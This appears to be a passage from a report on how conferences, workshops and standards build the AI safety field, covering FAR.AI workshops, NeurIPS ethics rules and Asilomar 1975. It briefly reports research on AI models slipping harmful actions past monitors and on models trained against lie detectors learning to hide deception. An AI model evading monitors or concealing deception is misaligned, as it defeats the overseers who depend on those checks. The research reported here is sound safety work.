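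On the other hand, an early standard gives later authors something to improve. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) could adapt general guidance from NIST and ISO/IEC to the particular problems of general-purpose models instead of first inventing a whole system of risk management. Rules about process may also be worth having even when good tests exist. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, not just because the test flights succeeded.

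The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 supports both sides, because JTC 21 lost time arguing about the existing text but could also reuse parts of it. Nobody knows whether JTC 21 would have finished sooner if it had written the standard from scratch.

An early standard can require companies to report accidents within two days or to publish how they tested their models. Those duties will probably still make sense when the science has improved, but a numerical limit based on today's tests may not. ISO normally reviews a standard within five years, which is far too long for such a limit, so a committee that sets one should also give it an expiry date.

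## How are conferences used to draw researchers into AI safety?

A committee can't standardise a test for a dangerous ability until someone has invented a good one, and most of the people who could do that are working on something else. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers published at twelve leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. By their classification, only 2,874, about 3%, were purely about safety. A big conference therefore gives organisers many potential recruits to AI safety, though nearly all of them came for other reasons.

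In most sciences, researchers publish in journals and discuss their work at conferences, but machine learning researchers do both at conferences. They submit full papers, other researchers review them, and the conference publishes the ones it accepts. Universities and companies look for papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the most prestigious of these conferences, when deciding whom to hire, so doctoral students who want good jobs have a strong reason to submit papers there and attend.

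Conferences are less important for spreading news. Adam Gleave, who founded the research non-profit FAR.AI, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference starts. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, complains in the same article that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish anything. An organiser can still benefit from a conference's reputation and the people who attend.

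Many safety researchers have not published at machine learning conferences. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 about the reasons he heard from those outside universities: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Krueger also told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered AI alignment, the attempt to make AI act in line with human values, "very fringe". The two attitudes probably reinforced each other, since academics who never saw safety work at their own conferences had little reason to change their minds.

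### Workshops inside a large conference

In 2021 AI safety had no independent conference, but workshops and panels on it had become a regular part of NeurIPS, ICML and the AAAI conference, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021). A workshop, such as the Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS in 2022, usually lasts a day and has talks and posters on one subject. Its organisers apply to the main conference for a room, and anyone who has paid to attend the workshops can normally join. A social is less formal, often an hour or two in the evening for people with a shared interest to talk.

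Workshops at larger conferences are the best format for reaching people who would never travel to a meeting about AI safety but might attend one at a conference they were already at. For example, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) proposes a competition on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The organisers planned to advertise it at two workshops at ICML and one each at ACL and EMNLP, which are conferences on language processing, and to approach pure mathematicians through their own contacts. All participants could submit a technical report, and the organisers would invite the strongest to present in person. They also hoped to offer $500 for the best method in each track, if a sponsor agreed to pay.

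Presenters at such a workshop get comments on unfinished work and perhaps make a few new acquaintances. The main weakness is that the attention is shallow, because other workshops run at the same time and casual visitors can leave after one talk. The organisers also have to reapply each year, and the conference can turn them down.

### FAR.AI's workshops

A co-located workshop is a smaller meeting held beside a large conference, in the same city and week, to draw on its attendees. A professor whose university is already paying for the flight to the conference needs only an extra night or two in a hotel to attend. FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops are the best-documented case in AI safety. FAR.AI held them alongside NeurIPS in New Orleans in 2023, ICML in Vienna in 2024 and ICLR in Singapore in 2025. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports that over 300 researchers came on 1 and 2 December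 2025, just before NeurIPS. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that nearly 200 people attended a one-day workshop beside ICML in July 2026.

FAR.AI chooses who attends its events, unlike the organisers of a workshop inside NeurIPS. People who want to come fill in an expression of interest. In San Diego, Sam Bowman of Anthropic went through a 60-page report on the risk of sabotage by one of his company's models. Asa Cooper Stickland of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, described exercises in which one team tried to get harmful actions past another team's monitors. Even after the monitors improved, 6% of the attacks succeeded when the monitors were limited to a 1% false alarm rate. Reducing that figure is a problem that a researcher from another part of machine learning could work on. The programme also included a panel of the leading funders of alignment research,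 where newcomers could learn who might pay for their work.

The workshops bring competitors together too. The speakers in Seoul included staff from OpenAI and Alibaba and researchers from Tsinghua and Fudan universities. Jiayu Shen of Alibaba presented the company's six principles and 43 more specific guidelines for how its models should behave, and admitted that checking whether a model follows them all is still unsolved. Such talks are useful for comparing practices, though they don't commit a company to anything.

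Gleave has used the workshops to argue for standards. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises his opening talk in London, where he said that companies and governments can't hold one another accountable without a shared definition of a safe system. In Seoul he asked for a technical standard that would assure safety with better than 99% confidence. Nobody knows how to write one yet, for reasons the biological weapons example illustrated, but a workshop is a sensible place to ask because many of the attendees design tests.

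Research can also move between the workshop and the main conference. Chris Cundy of FAR.AI spoke in Seoul about the Obfuscation Atlas, a study of what happens when developers train a model against a lie detector. He and his colleagues found that increasing the penalty for deception mostly taught the model to hide it. Stefan Heimersheim of Google DeepMind had presented the same work in London in March, and ICML gave the paper an honourable mention. Specialists could question the work at the workshops, and the award gave it standing with people who had never heard of FAR.AI.

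FAR.AI held its London workshop apart from any large conference, on 2 and 3 March 2026, and still attracted more than 200 people, slightly more than in Seoul. These figures therefore don't show that holding a workshop alongside a large conference increases attendance. London already has many safety researchers. Of the 34 speakers FAR.AI lists, eight worked for Google DeepMind and four for AISI. A shared location may still bring in different people, which matters more for recruitment than total attendance, but FAR.AI's figures don't separate newcomers from regulars.

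A co-located workshop is most valuable to people who are already curious enough about AI safety to apply. Its main weakness as a recruiting tool is that people who have never considered AI safety won't apply.

### A conference with its own proceedings

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its second annual conference in Paris in February 2026. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI* (2026). The article is admiring and calls the meeting more important than Davos, so the attendance figure is best treated as approximate. If it is roughly right, the conference was more than twice the size of FAR.AI's San Diego workshop.

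Authors get onto the programme through peer review, and AAAI Press publishes their papers. Publication matters to a young academic because a hiring committee may give little credit for a blog post or a good conversation. AAAI Press allows ten pages of content plus references and gives each paper a permanent identifier, which makes it easier to find and cite. In return, authors normally sign over the copyright.

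The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference contain 58 items on a wide range of subjects. One paper tests whether frontier models can act stealthily, and another proposes an international agreement against building superintelligence too early. Others deal with AI companies' environmental policies, privacy, and software that predicts foot complications in diabetic patients. This breadth may lead researchers who study algorithmic discrimination to talk to those who study loss of control. But a statistician who publishes there on diabetic foot complications hasn't necessarily joined the field of AI safety.

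A separate conference can't draw on the NeurIPS audience, so it mostly attracts people who already care about its subject. New proceedings also have little prestige, and researchers with a strong paper may prefer to send it to ICML. Publication isn't quick either. Roytburg and Miller's study is in the IASEAI proceedings, which came out on 15 July 2026, but it had been publicly available since December.

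NeurIPS has less to offer some disciplines, though. Pure mathematicians build their careers on journal papers and have little professional reason to attend. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide that invites mathematicians into the field, recommends FAR.AI's workshops and ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment. It also lists open problems and suggests picking one whose language "already feels like home". A specialised meeting can then be a good next step, because the other people there will understand the mathematics.

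### Small closed meetings

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, invited a few dozen AI researchers and other experts to Puerto Rico in January 2015. It kept journalists out and let participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This privacy probably made it easier for established academics to discuss advanced AI when worrying about it could damage a researcher's reputation. Many participants signed an open letter on research priorities, and Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research soon afterwards.

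People hear candid opinions at a meeting like this and form closer relationships than they would at a poster session. It can also be a good way to plan work on one problem. According to its *Events* page, FAR.AI runs specialised workshops for focused research and coordination, in addition to its general ones. One was a 2025 conference in London on AI control, the study of how to limit harm from an AI system that is trying to get around its safeguards.

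Closed meetings are limited because organisers can invite only people they have heard of. They can win over a well-known professor, who may then bring in students, but they won't find an unknown student in another country. Outsiders also can't check what the participants said, and may suspect that a small group is setting the field's priorities in private.

### What organisers have to decide

The hardest choice for organizers is probably whom to admit. *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026) describes FAR.AI's London workshop from the perspective of a newcomer who had worked in physics and industry before joining an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. The application form asked about her background, what she hoped to achieve, and whom she wanted to meet. She estimates that FAR.AI invited about 15% of the fellows who applied. She knew of about four who got in, so the estimate rests on fewer than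 30 applications.

She had three or four arranged conversations a day, plus others over coffee and meals. She was studying whether methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge remove it or just suppress it. Explaining the project repeatedly helped her describe it more clearly. Two people independently sent her to the same expert, who gave her feedback as if he were reviewing a paper. She also met a possible collaborator. She thinks the selection of attendees helped, because people assumed anyone there was worth talking to.

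This is one account by somebody who enjoyed the workshop, and people whom FAR.AI rejected might describe the process differently. Her experience suggests that a selective workshop can help a beginner become a better researcher, but she had already changed careers when she applied, so it is little evidence of whether such a workshop can persuade a stranger to join the field. Open admission is better for that, though experts may give less of their time if they expect most conversations to be unproductive.

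Organisers also have to decide whether the papers will be archival, meaning that they count as formally published. An archival conference gives authors a publication straight away, but large conferences will generally refuse the paper afterwards. A non-archival workshop, such as those interpretability researchers attend at ICML, lets authors present a rough version in July and submit the finished paper somewhere more prestigious later. The non-archival option seems better for attracting established machine learning researchers, who have other places to publish. People who work on law or policy may have more use for the publication.

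Organisers with spare money can spend it on prizes or travel grants. A $500 prize won't change anybody's career, but it may persuade a student to try a problem. It also goes to people who could afford to do the work without knowing whether they would win. A travel grant helps somebody who couldn't otherwise come, so it is probably the better choice if the organiser wants people from countries with few safety researchers. For a workshop held alongside NeurIPS, even a small grant could be enough, since some attendees will already have paid for the trip.

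### The charge that the field is closed

An organiser might get all of this right and still recruit only people who think alike. The best-known version of this worry comes from Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal *First Monday*. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and human extinction have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.)

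One account begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows online forums and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers on the same forums. Each step makes the next more natural, and the student never has to deal with anyone who disagrees with the basic ideas.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) is an ethnography, based on observing how the community behaves rather than on a survey or experiment. It covers four parts of the community, which are online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The study found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, which help the community gain influence but may also give its members the same blind spots.

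Money is a large part of the argument. Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she and her co-authors began the work in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried was giving away part of his cryptocurrency fortune. Some of his foundation's grants let computer science professors take a term off teaching to do research. Ahmed said the recipients thought of this as an ordinary grant and didn't ask about the ideas behind it. The foundation collapsed with his company later that year, but she found in 2024 that the community was bigger than ever.

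Ahmed and colleagues studied four parts of the community, and conferences were not among them, but their argument extends fairly naturally to FAR.AI's workshops. At a selective workshop, organisers decide who is promising, funders explain what they want to support, and newcomers learn the vocabulary they will need to apply for money. The newcomer in London found all this friendly and helpful, which is compatible with the critique because a welcoming community can still teach everyone to ask the same questions.

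The study's method is good for showing how the parts of the community fit together, but less so for showing how closed it is, because that requires a comparison with neighbouring groups such as AI ethics, which Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out. The review process was also unusual. The editors of the special issue told Hendrix that many of its papers had struggled to get published elsewhere and that the contributors reviewed one another's work. One contributor, Jacob Metcalf, said earlier reviewers had been uncomfortable with criticism of the computing community. That may be true, and review by sympathetic colleagues doesn't make the observations wrong, but it is also what critics of AI safety complain about.

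Transformer later made a similar case with more detail about money and friendships. It reports that Coefficient Giving, Transformer's own main funder, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. Researchers and funders often live in the same few places, and some share houses or are married to each other. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, admitted it was much easier to take someone he knew than to vet a stranger. The article also describes harm to the research itself. Academics who study language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability didn't engage with mainstream conferences and kept reinventing existing methods.

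### Replies, and signs of broadening

Some readers disputed the article in comments on Transformer's site. One thought most of the critique was a few years out of date, because field-building organisations had recruited mainly among rationalists and effective altruists before ChatGPT but now also recruited outside those groups, for example by advertising on LinkedIn. Another pointed out that AISI had held a conference for academics and offered £15 million in grants, and that most participants in MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, published at main conferences. MATS also sponsors NeurIPS. The commenters seem to know the field well, but their comments are not independent evidence. Some of the claims would be easy to check.

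The reader who called the critique out of date also doubted that universities would do better in a fair comparison. Roytburg and Miller made a roughly similar comparison, using co-authorship in 6,442 papers they selected on AI safety or AI ethics. Overall, 83.1% of the links between co-authors joined people in the same field. Among links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, while 68.2% of links involving an ethics researcher were with another ethics researcher. On this measure, safety researchers work within their own field slightly more than ethics researchers do.

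Connections between the groups are also fragile, since 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of these connections. But Roytburg and Miller's description of the structure as "deeply insular" may be too strong, because they sorted people using lists of keywords, and 51% of the authors in the network matched keywords from both lists. They also counted workshops only if the papers appeared in a conference's proceedings, so a friendship between members of different groups that began at a non-archival workshop would show up in their data only if it later led to a joint paper.

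Separate conferences may have helped keep AI ethics and AI safety researchers apart. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes how two venues for ethics research, AIES and FAccT, gained prominence as researchers and policymakers developed ethical principles for AI. An ethics researcher can build a career at these conferences without meeting many people from AI safety, just as someone who goes only to alignment workshops can build one without meeting many people from ethics. IASEAI, which has both subjects in its name, is an attempt to change this, but its first published proceedings came out too late to affect Roytburg and Miller's results.

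Part of the disagreement is about what "AI safety" refers to. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews mainly peer-reviewed research and finds work on a wide range of risks, which it presents as evidence against equating the field with fears of human extinction. But the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe develops many of its ideas on forums, which a review of peer-reviewed papers largely leaves out. Both accounts could be right if the field at the conferences is broad and a narrower, better-funded community works partly outside them.

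In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed is concerned about how far the AI safety community's ideas have spread, and says that about a fifth of the people on *TIME*'s recent lists of influential people in AI come from AI safety. More recruits wouldn't satisfy her, and from her point of view a workshop that attracts 300 researchers could be part of the problem. Attendance figures are good evidence against the claim that the field keeps people out, but not against the claim that it brings them in on its own terms.

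It would be better evidence if outsiders and critics were heard, and FAR.AI's workshops have included some. In London, Christopher Summerfield of Oxford University and AISI compared research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, to studies from the 1970s that claimed to have taught apes language. He argued that the methods can be circular. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who has tried to connect safety and ethics research, spoke in San Diego. However, FAR.AI chose both speakers, and Summerfield works partly for a government institute that is firmly part of the field. IASEAI is more promising because a critic can get in by submitting a good paper, as Roytburg and Miller did.

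## Can a conference change what researchers are expected to do?

A conference that publishes papers can make rules that researchers must follow if they want to be published there. A meeting that publishes nothing can only issue a statement, which people may or may not act on. Yet one such statement, from 1975, for years restricted what American biologists could do in their laboratories.

### The NeurIPS impact statement

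In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring a statement of "broader impact" in every paper. *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, an online post from the time, quotes the new rule. Authors had to discuss the ethical aspects of their work and its future consequences for society, good and bad. NeurIPS also warned that it could reject a paper on ethical grounds even if the science was good.

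Many authors had never written anything like this. A researcher with a faster way to train image classifiers was used to proving that it was faster, but now also had to think about who might use it. Several groups published advice. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), a survey of how researchers reacted to the requirement, lists a guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI, for which Cihon had written his report on standards. The rule gave the Centre a chance to advise machine learning researchers who would otherwise have had little reason to read its work.

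*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) groups a sample of 300 statements by theme. Some themes concern how authors wrote about consequences, such as how specific and certain they were. Others concern the subjects they discussed, such as privacy, bias, jobs or the environment, and what they recommended to prevent harm. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) covers all 1,898 statements from that year and adds the authors' locations and types of employer, so that others can make comparisons, such as between universities and companies. It concludes that authors need better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion of what a good statement looks like.

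These studies can show what authors wrote, but not whether the rule changed their research. 1,898 papers included a statement because publication depended on it, and most authors probably wrote theirs just before the deadline, after finishing the work. The statements also come only from papers that NeurIPS accepted, so we cannot use them to learn about projects that researchers dropped or redesigned because the work would have been embarrassing to explain. Safety researchers would care most about those projects. Authors may also learn to write a harmless paragraph, and readers might then assume that somebody has thought about the dangers.

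### From a statement to a checklist

The requirement lasted one year. In March 2021 the new programme chairs announced a checklist to replace it (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*). The checklist covers reproducibility and transparency as well as ethics and effects on society. In its ethics guidelines, NeurIPS (2021) wanted authors to comment on, for example, whether their data identify individuals or contain biases about race or gender.

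NeurIPS rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing, but under its guidance, answering "no" or "not applicable" isn't generally grounds for rejection. Authors can justify a "no" by explaining, for example, that a calculation would have taken too much computing power. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the checklist requires people to consider risks but doesn't set a limit on them.

One good reason to be lenient is that most authors would stop admitting that a method could help fraudsters if the admission got their papers rejected. NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about possible harms. But authors who tick the boxes without much thought also have little to fear.

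NeurIPS still requires the checklist but not a section on broader impacts, according to its main handbook (2026). Authors should consider the harm their work might do and may discuss it wherever they like. The main text is limited to nine pages, so a paragraph about misuse takes up space that could go to another experiment, unless it goes in an appendix.

Suppose a doctoral student has trained a language model to write more persuasive messages. In 2020 she would have had to write a section on its good and bad uses. In 2026 she fills in the checklist and, under the conference's code of ethics, is expected to say whether her method could help with fraud or impersonating public figures. If a reviewer thinks she has ignored a serious danger, he can flag the paper. An ethics reviewer then reads it and might suggest that she release the model only to people who accept certain conditions. She can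 reply, and the ordinary reviewers consider the comments when they decide.

Ethics reviewers each handle up to five papers and can't reject any of them. NeurIPS (2026) stresses in its call for volunteers that ethics review isn't meant as a punishment. The programme chairs can reject a paper that grossly violates the code, but they rarely do, and in past cases they invited the authors to revise and resubmit it.

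Outsiders can't easily judge how well the system works. NeurIPS doesn't reveal which papers reviewers flagged, and it publishes an accepted paper's ethics reviews only if the authors choose to make them public. This protects people from public suspicion over what may be a misunderstanding. It also means other researchers rarely see what NeurIPS considers acceptable, so they can't learn much from its decisions.

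The NeurIPS code contains a few firm prohibitions, such as one on research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Most of the other provisions are requests that authors consider a danger or disclose it. Authors should think about whether people could use their work to injure or kill, and should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. The code doesn't specifically cover models that deceive their testers, and it doesn't require any particular test for dangerous abilities. Conference rules could in principle spread such tests, but so far the rules have mostly promoted disclosure.

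NeurIPS cannot control what people publish elsewhere. It allows authors to post papers online before review, so a dangerous method may already be public by the time an ethics reviewer objects. Its rules have the most influence on people who need the publication, such as doctoral students, and less on a company releasing a frontier model, which can describe the model on its own website.

The best evidence that NeurIPS influenced expectations comes from other conferences. It piloted ethics review in 2020, and by the end of 2021, according to NeurIPS, ACL, CVPR, ICLR and EMNLP had also taken steps to set ethical expectations. Some of them may have acted independently. The influence of the NeurIPS checklist is clearer, because ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for language-processing conferences, describes its own checklist as largely based on it. ACL Rolling Review also expects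 authors to discuss possible effects on society in the paper. A researcher who moves between these conferences now meets similar questions at each and may come to see them as part of writing a paper, which is a real but fairly modest change in what the field expects.

### Asilomar, 1975

The most famous attempt by scientists to set rules at a meeting concerned recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the experiment after consulting other colleagues.

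*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives a detailed account of what followed. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, from 1975 to 1981, so he knew the events well but also had a stake in how they looked.

By 1973 a new enzyme had made it much easier to cut and join DNA. At a conference that June, the scientists who were still there on the last morning voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. Berg led the resulting committee. In July 1974 it asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. The committee also asked NIH to appoint advisers and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

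The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 people attended, roughly 90 from the United States and 60 from 12 other countries. Nearly all were molecular biologists, and Berg decided whom to invite. Sixteen journalists could watch if they agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

The participants argued a lot, partly because each group of specialists feared that outsiders would restrict its work. On the third evening, several lawyers spoke. One described how laboratories might be sued over accidents and suggested that even the US Secretary of Labor might end up in charge of the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement.

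The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the participants argued over it until lunch. It allowed most work to resume with safeguards, which were to be stronger for riskier experiments. These included secure laboratories and the use of weakened organisms that couldn't survive if they escaped. The statement ruled out a few experiments entirely. Only four or five people voted against it, among them James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had signed the call for a moratorium the year before.

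The meeting had no authority over laboratories, but NIH had a great deal, because it paid for much of the research. The next day NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. An American biologist who broke them now risked losing her funding.

NIH issued fuller guidelines in June 1976. On the same day, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised meeting about banning the research completely, including at Harvard and MIT. So the scientists' agreement didn't settle the matter with the public. NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978, when researchers had more experience and the feared disasters had not happened.

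### Did the scientists regulate themselves?

People often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can regulate themselves. A critical article summarised by the Center for Genetics and Society calls the meeting "near-mythic" and argues that this belief in self-regulation has mattered more than the meeting's particular rules. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) defends the belief using the history of the first NIH guidelines. But those guidelines came from a government agency that was also the researchers' main funder, which makes them an odd example of self-regulation.

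The moratorium is better evidence. Between July 1974 and February 1975, scientists held back from the two kinds of experiment although no agency had ordered them to. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama promised in a letter to hundreds of colleagues to stop work he had already begun. This was a sacrifice in such a competitive field. But the pause covered only a small part of the research, and scientists expected a meeting within months to end it.

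A less famous episode suggests that promises alone would not have lasted. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, wanted to share some hybrid viruses he thought might be dangerous, but only with people who would take precautions. NIH agreed to make outside researchers sign a memorandum first. According to Fredrickson, some who signed didn't keep to it.

Nobody can tell whether biologists would have followed the Asilomar statement without NIH, because NIH, the meeting's main sponsor, adopted it just a day later. The scientists deserve credit for raising the alarm, writing most of the rules and asking for official oversight half a year before they met. But the power to enforce the rules lay with their funder, and fear of worse rules from outsiders helped the scientists agree.

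The agreement was also limited by who was there. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists shouldn't make these decisions without the public, but the participants never formally discussed it. The Soviet delegation ended the meeting with a short speech about how a divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. American funding rules, however, could not restrain Soviet scientists. *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (South Seattle Emerald, 2025) reports that Soviet molecular biologists had agreed to develop biological weapons in return for more money for their laboratories, and that the Soviet scientists at Asilomar "played dumb".

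This makes Asilomar an awkward model for AI. Governments pay for much academic research on machine learning, but companies pay for frontier models and don't need grants to train them. In a case study of Asilomar, Grace considers the size of the field and commercial involvement among the circumstances of the meeting. AI is now larger and more commercial than molecular biology was in 1975, which makes it much harder to organise. Berg could choose most of the leading people himself, and they could meet in a chapel.

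### Attempts to repeat it in AI

Participants in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico agreed on an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. The letter forbade nothing, so it needed no enforcement. Its influence came largely through grants, which researchers could apply for without being persuaded by the letter. That summer, the institute awarded 37 grants worth about $7 million, using part of Elon Musk's $10 million donation and a contribution from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

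In January 2017 the institute brought more than a hundred researchers, executives and academics from other subjects to Asilomar, presumably with the earlier meeting in mind. They adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants. Under one of them, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI were among the thousands who signed, and California's legislature endorsed the principles in a non-binding resolution the following year. The 90% rule made the list more credible, but it also favoured wording that people could interpret as they liked, so a company that signed could decide for itself what counted as cutting a corner.

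In March 2023 the institute tried something closer to the moratorium of 1974, publishing an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. Berg and his colleagues had asked other scientists to join them in giving up their own experiments, whereas most people who signed the 2023 letter were not training such systems themselves.

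The organisers of the 2025 Singapore Conference on AI returned to research priorities. More than 100 people from 11 countries, working in universities, companies and governments, met on 26 April 2025, according to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The consensus deals only with general-purpose AI, according to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*. The *Singapore Consensus* divides the work into assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and controlling them after release.

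Singapore's government, which hosted the conference, calls the resulting list of research topics "a significant international milestone" in *Strengthening global AI Safety*. That description is generous, because participants did not have to fund the topics or work on them, and the organisers describe the list as a living document open to further comments. Agreement across so many countries is still useful, because a researcher in one of them can tell a sceptical funder that the subject has international support. It is hard to know whether the list has changed what anyone studies, since researchers were already working on many of its topics.

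The two lists of research topics were easier to agree on than Berg's restrictions because nobody had to stop doing anything. Rival laboratories may also find some safety research worth sharing. By contrast, the principle about cutting corners was subject to the Prisoner's Dilemma that Cihon described, and the 2017 meeting created no way to check who followed it.

### Why some meetings settle a question

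Raghu Garud's 2008 study of cochlear implants, published in the special issue that Lampel and Meyer introduced, shows how conferences can help settle a technical dispute. These implants let some deaf people hear by stimulating the nerve in the inner ear. In the 1970s and 1980s, some developers favoured a single channel, which was simpler and seemed safer but mainly conveyed the rhythm and loudness of speech. Others favoured several channels, which stimulate different parts of the inner ear and can convey more of the differences in pitch. Garud followed the dispute through a series of conferences.

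The two sides disagreed about both the design and what counted as success. A single channel looked good for giving patients some awareness of sound with little surgical risk, while several channels looked better for helping them understand speech without reading lips. Conferences brought both sides in front of the same surgeons, researchers and officials, who could compare results and argue about the tests. In 1988 an NIH conference concluded that multichannel devices appeared to have some advantages for adults. 3M, which sold the leading single-channel implant, left the business soon afterwards.

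The conferences were only partly responsible. Patients were using the devices, so evidence accumulated between meetings, and a regulator had to approve each product. Still, the meetings helped people agree on how to interpret that evidence. AI safety researchers similarly disagree about which tests of dangerous abilities to trust, but they have no equivalent of thousands of patients whose results could show who was right. A meeting on AI tests is therefore more likely to settle some of the disagreement if the participants first agree to try the competing tests on the same models.

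The United Nations climate conferences are a less encouraging example. Schüßler, Rüling and Wittneben (2013), in *Moving Deckchairs Around the Titanic?*, examined the conferences held between 1995 and 2012. Their full study, *On Melting Summits*, concludes that the conferences increasingly maintained the field of climate policy instead of changing it. The number of issues and the variety of attendees grew. Many attendees found the conferences useful for their own purposes, but what they did there had little connection with the central negotiations.

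At a climate conference, a company can promote its technology, a campaigner can meet donors and an academic can present a paper, so all of them have a reason to return next year even if the governments agree on nothing. The same could happen at AI safety conferences as they grow. If the papers are as varied as those at IASEAI, for example, participants would find it harder to agree on a rule about any one danger.

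The study ends in 2012, however, three years before the same series of conferences produced the Paris Agreement. That agreement did more than keep the process going, though how much it has achieved is debatable. A series of meetings can therefore seem stuck for years and then produce results, but it would be unwise to plan on that.

These cases support only tentative advice, because they are few and people tend to study meetings that became famous. The most important condition seems to be that someone who controls money, publication or market access is ready to act on the meeting's decisions. NIH was ready in 1975, and its committee met the morning after the meeting ended. A narrow question also helps. Berg's committee named two kinds of experiment, so a biologist could tell whether she was doing one of them, whereas a developer can't easily tell whether it has violated a principle about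 cutting corners. The people who would have to change their behaviour also need to attend, preferably with a reason to fear that others will decide for them if they fail to agree.

Governments can meet some of these conditions more easily than researchers can, because they can pass laws and pay for new institutions. Britain set up the institute now called AISI around the time of its 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, and many did. But governments have many interests besides safety, and they can refuse to sign a declaration, as the United States and Britain did at the Paris summit in 2025, whereas a researcher who refuses to complete the NeurIPS checklist can't have her paper published there.

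## How is the influence of a conference measured?

Asilomar's influence is unusually easy to trace because a government agency adopted the participants' statement the next day. Most conferences end without a statement or an agency to enforce one. Their organisers would like to know whether the people who came did anything afterwards that they wouldn't have done if they had stayed at home. The counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the conference, is hard to find out, and organisers of AI safety events have mostly measured easier things.

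### Stronger and weaker evidence

For a workshop meant to interest machine learning researchers in AI safety, the weakest measure of influence is attendance, which FAR.AI reports for its workshops. High attendance shows that the invitation was attractive. A satisfaction score is slightly more informative, since people who were bored probably learned little, but someone can enjoy two days with friends and then go back to what they were doing before. Asking attendees what they plan to do next gets closer to what organisers care about, but people can easily announce plans on the last afternoon and not follow through. It is better to wait six months and ask what they have done.

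The strongest evidence of a conference's influence comes from comparing attendees with similar people who did not attend. Suppose 30 of a workshop's 200 attendees later start a safety project. If 12% of similar people who didn't attend also start one in the same period, about 24 of the 30 would probably have done so anyway, and the workshop accounts for only about six. Anyone who applies to a safety workshop is already interested in safety, so a comparison with machine learning researchers in general would make almost any workshop look effective.

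### Surveys of attendees at three events

AI Safety Tokyo and Noeon Research held a conference called Technical AI Safety 2024 in Tokyo on 5 and 6 April of that year. They had four goals:

- to show Japanese researchers new to the field how people do technical safety research
- to let established researchers share ideas
- to earn both organisations a good international reputation
- to establish a "Schelling conference", meaning one that people attend because they expect everyone else to be there

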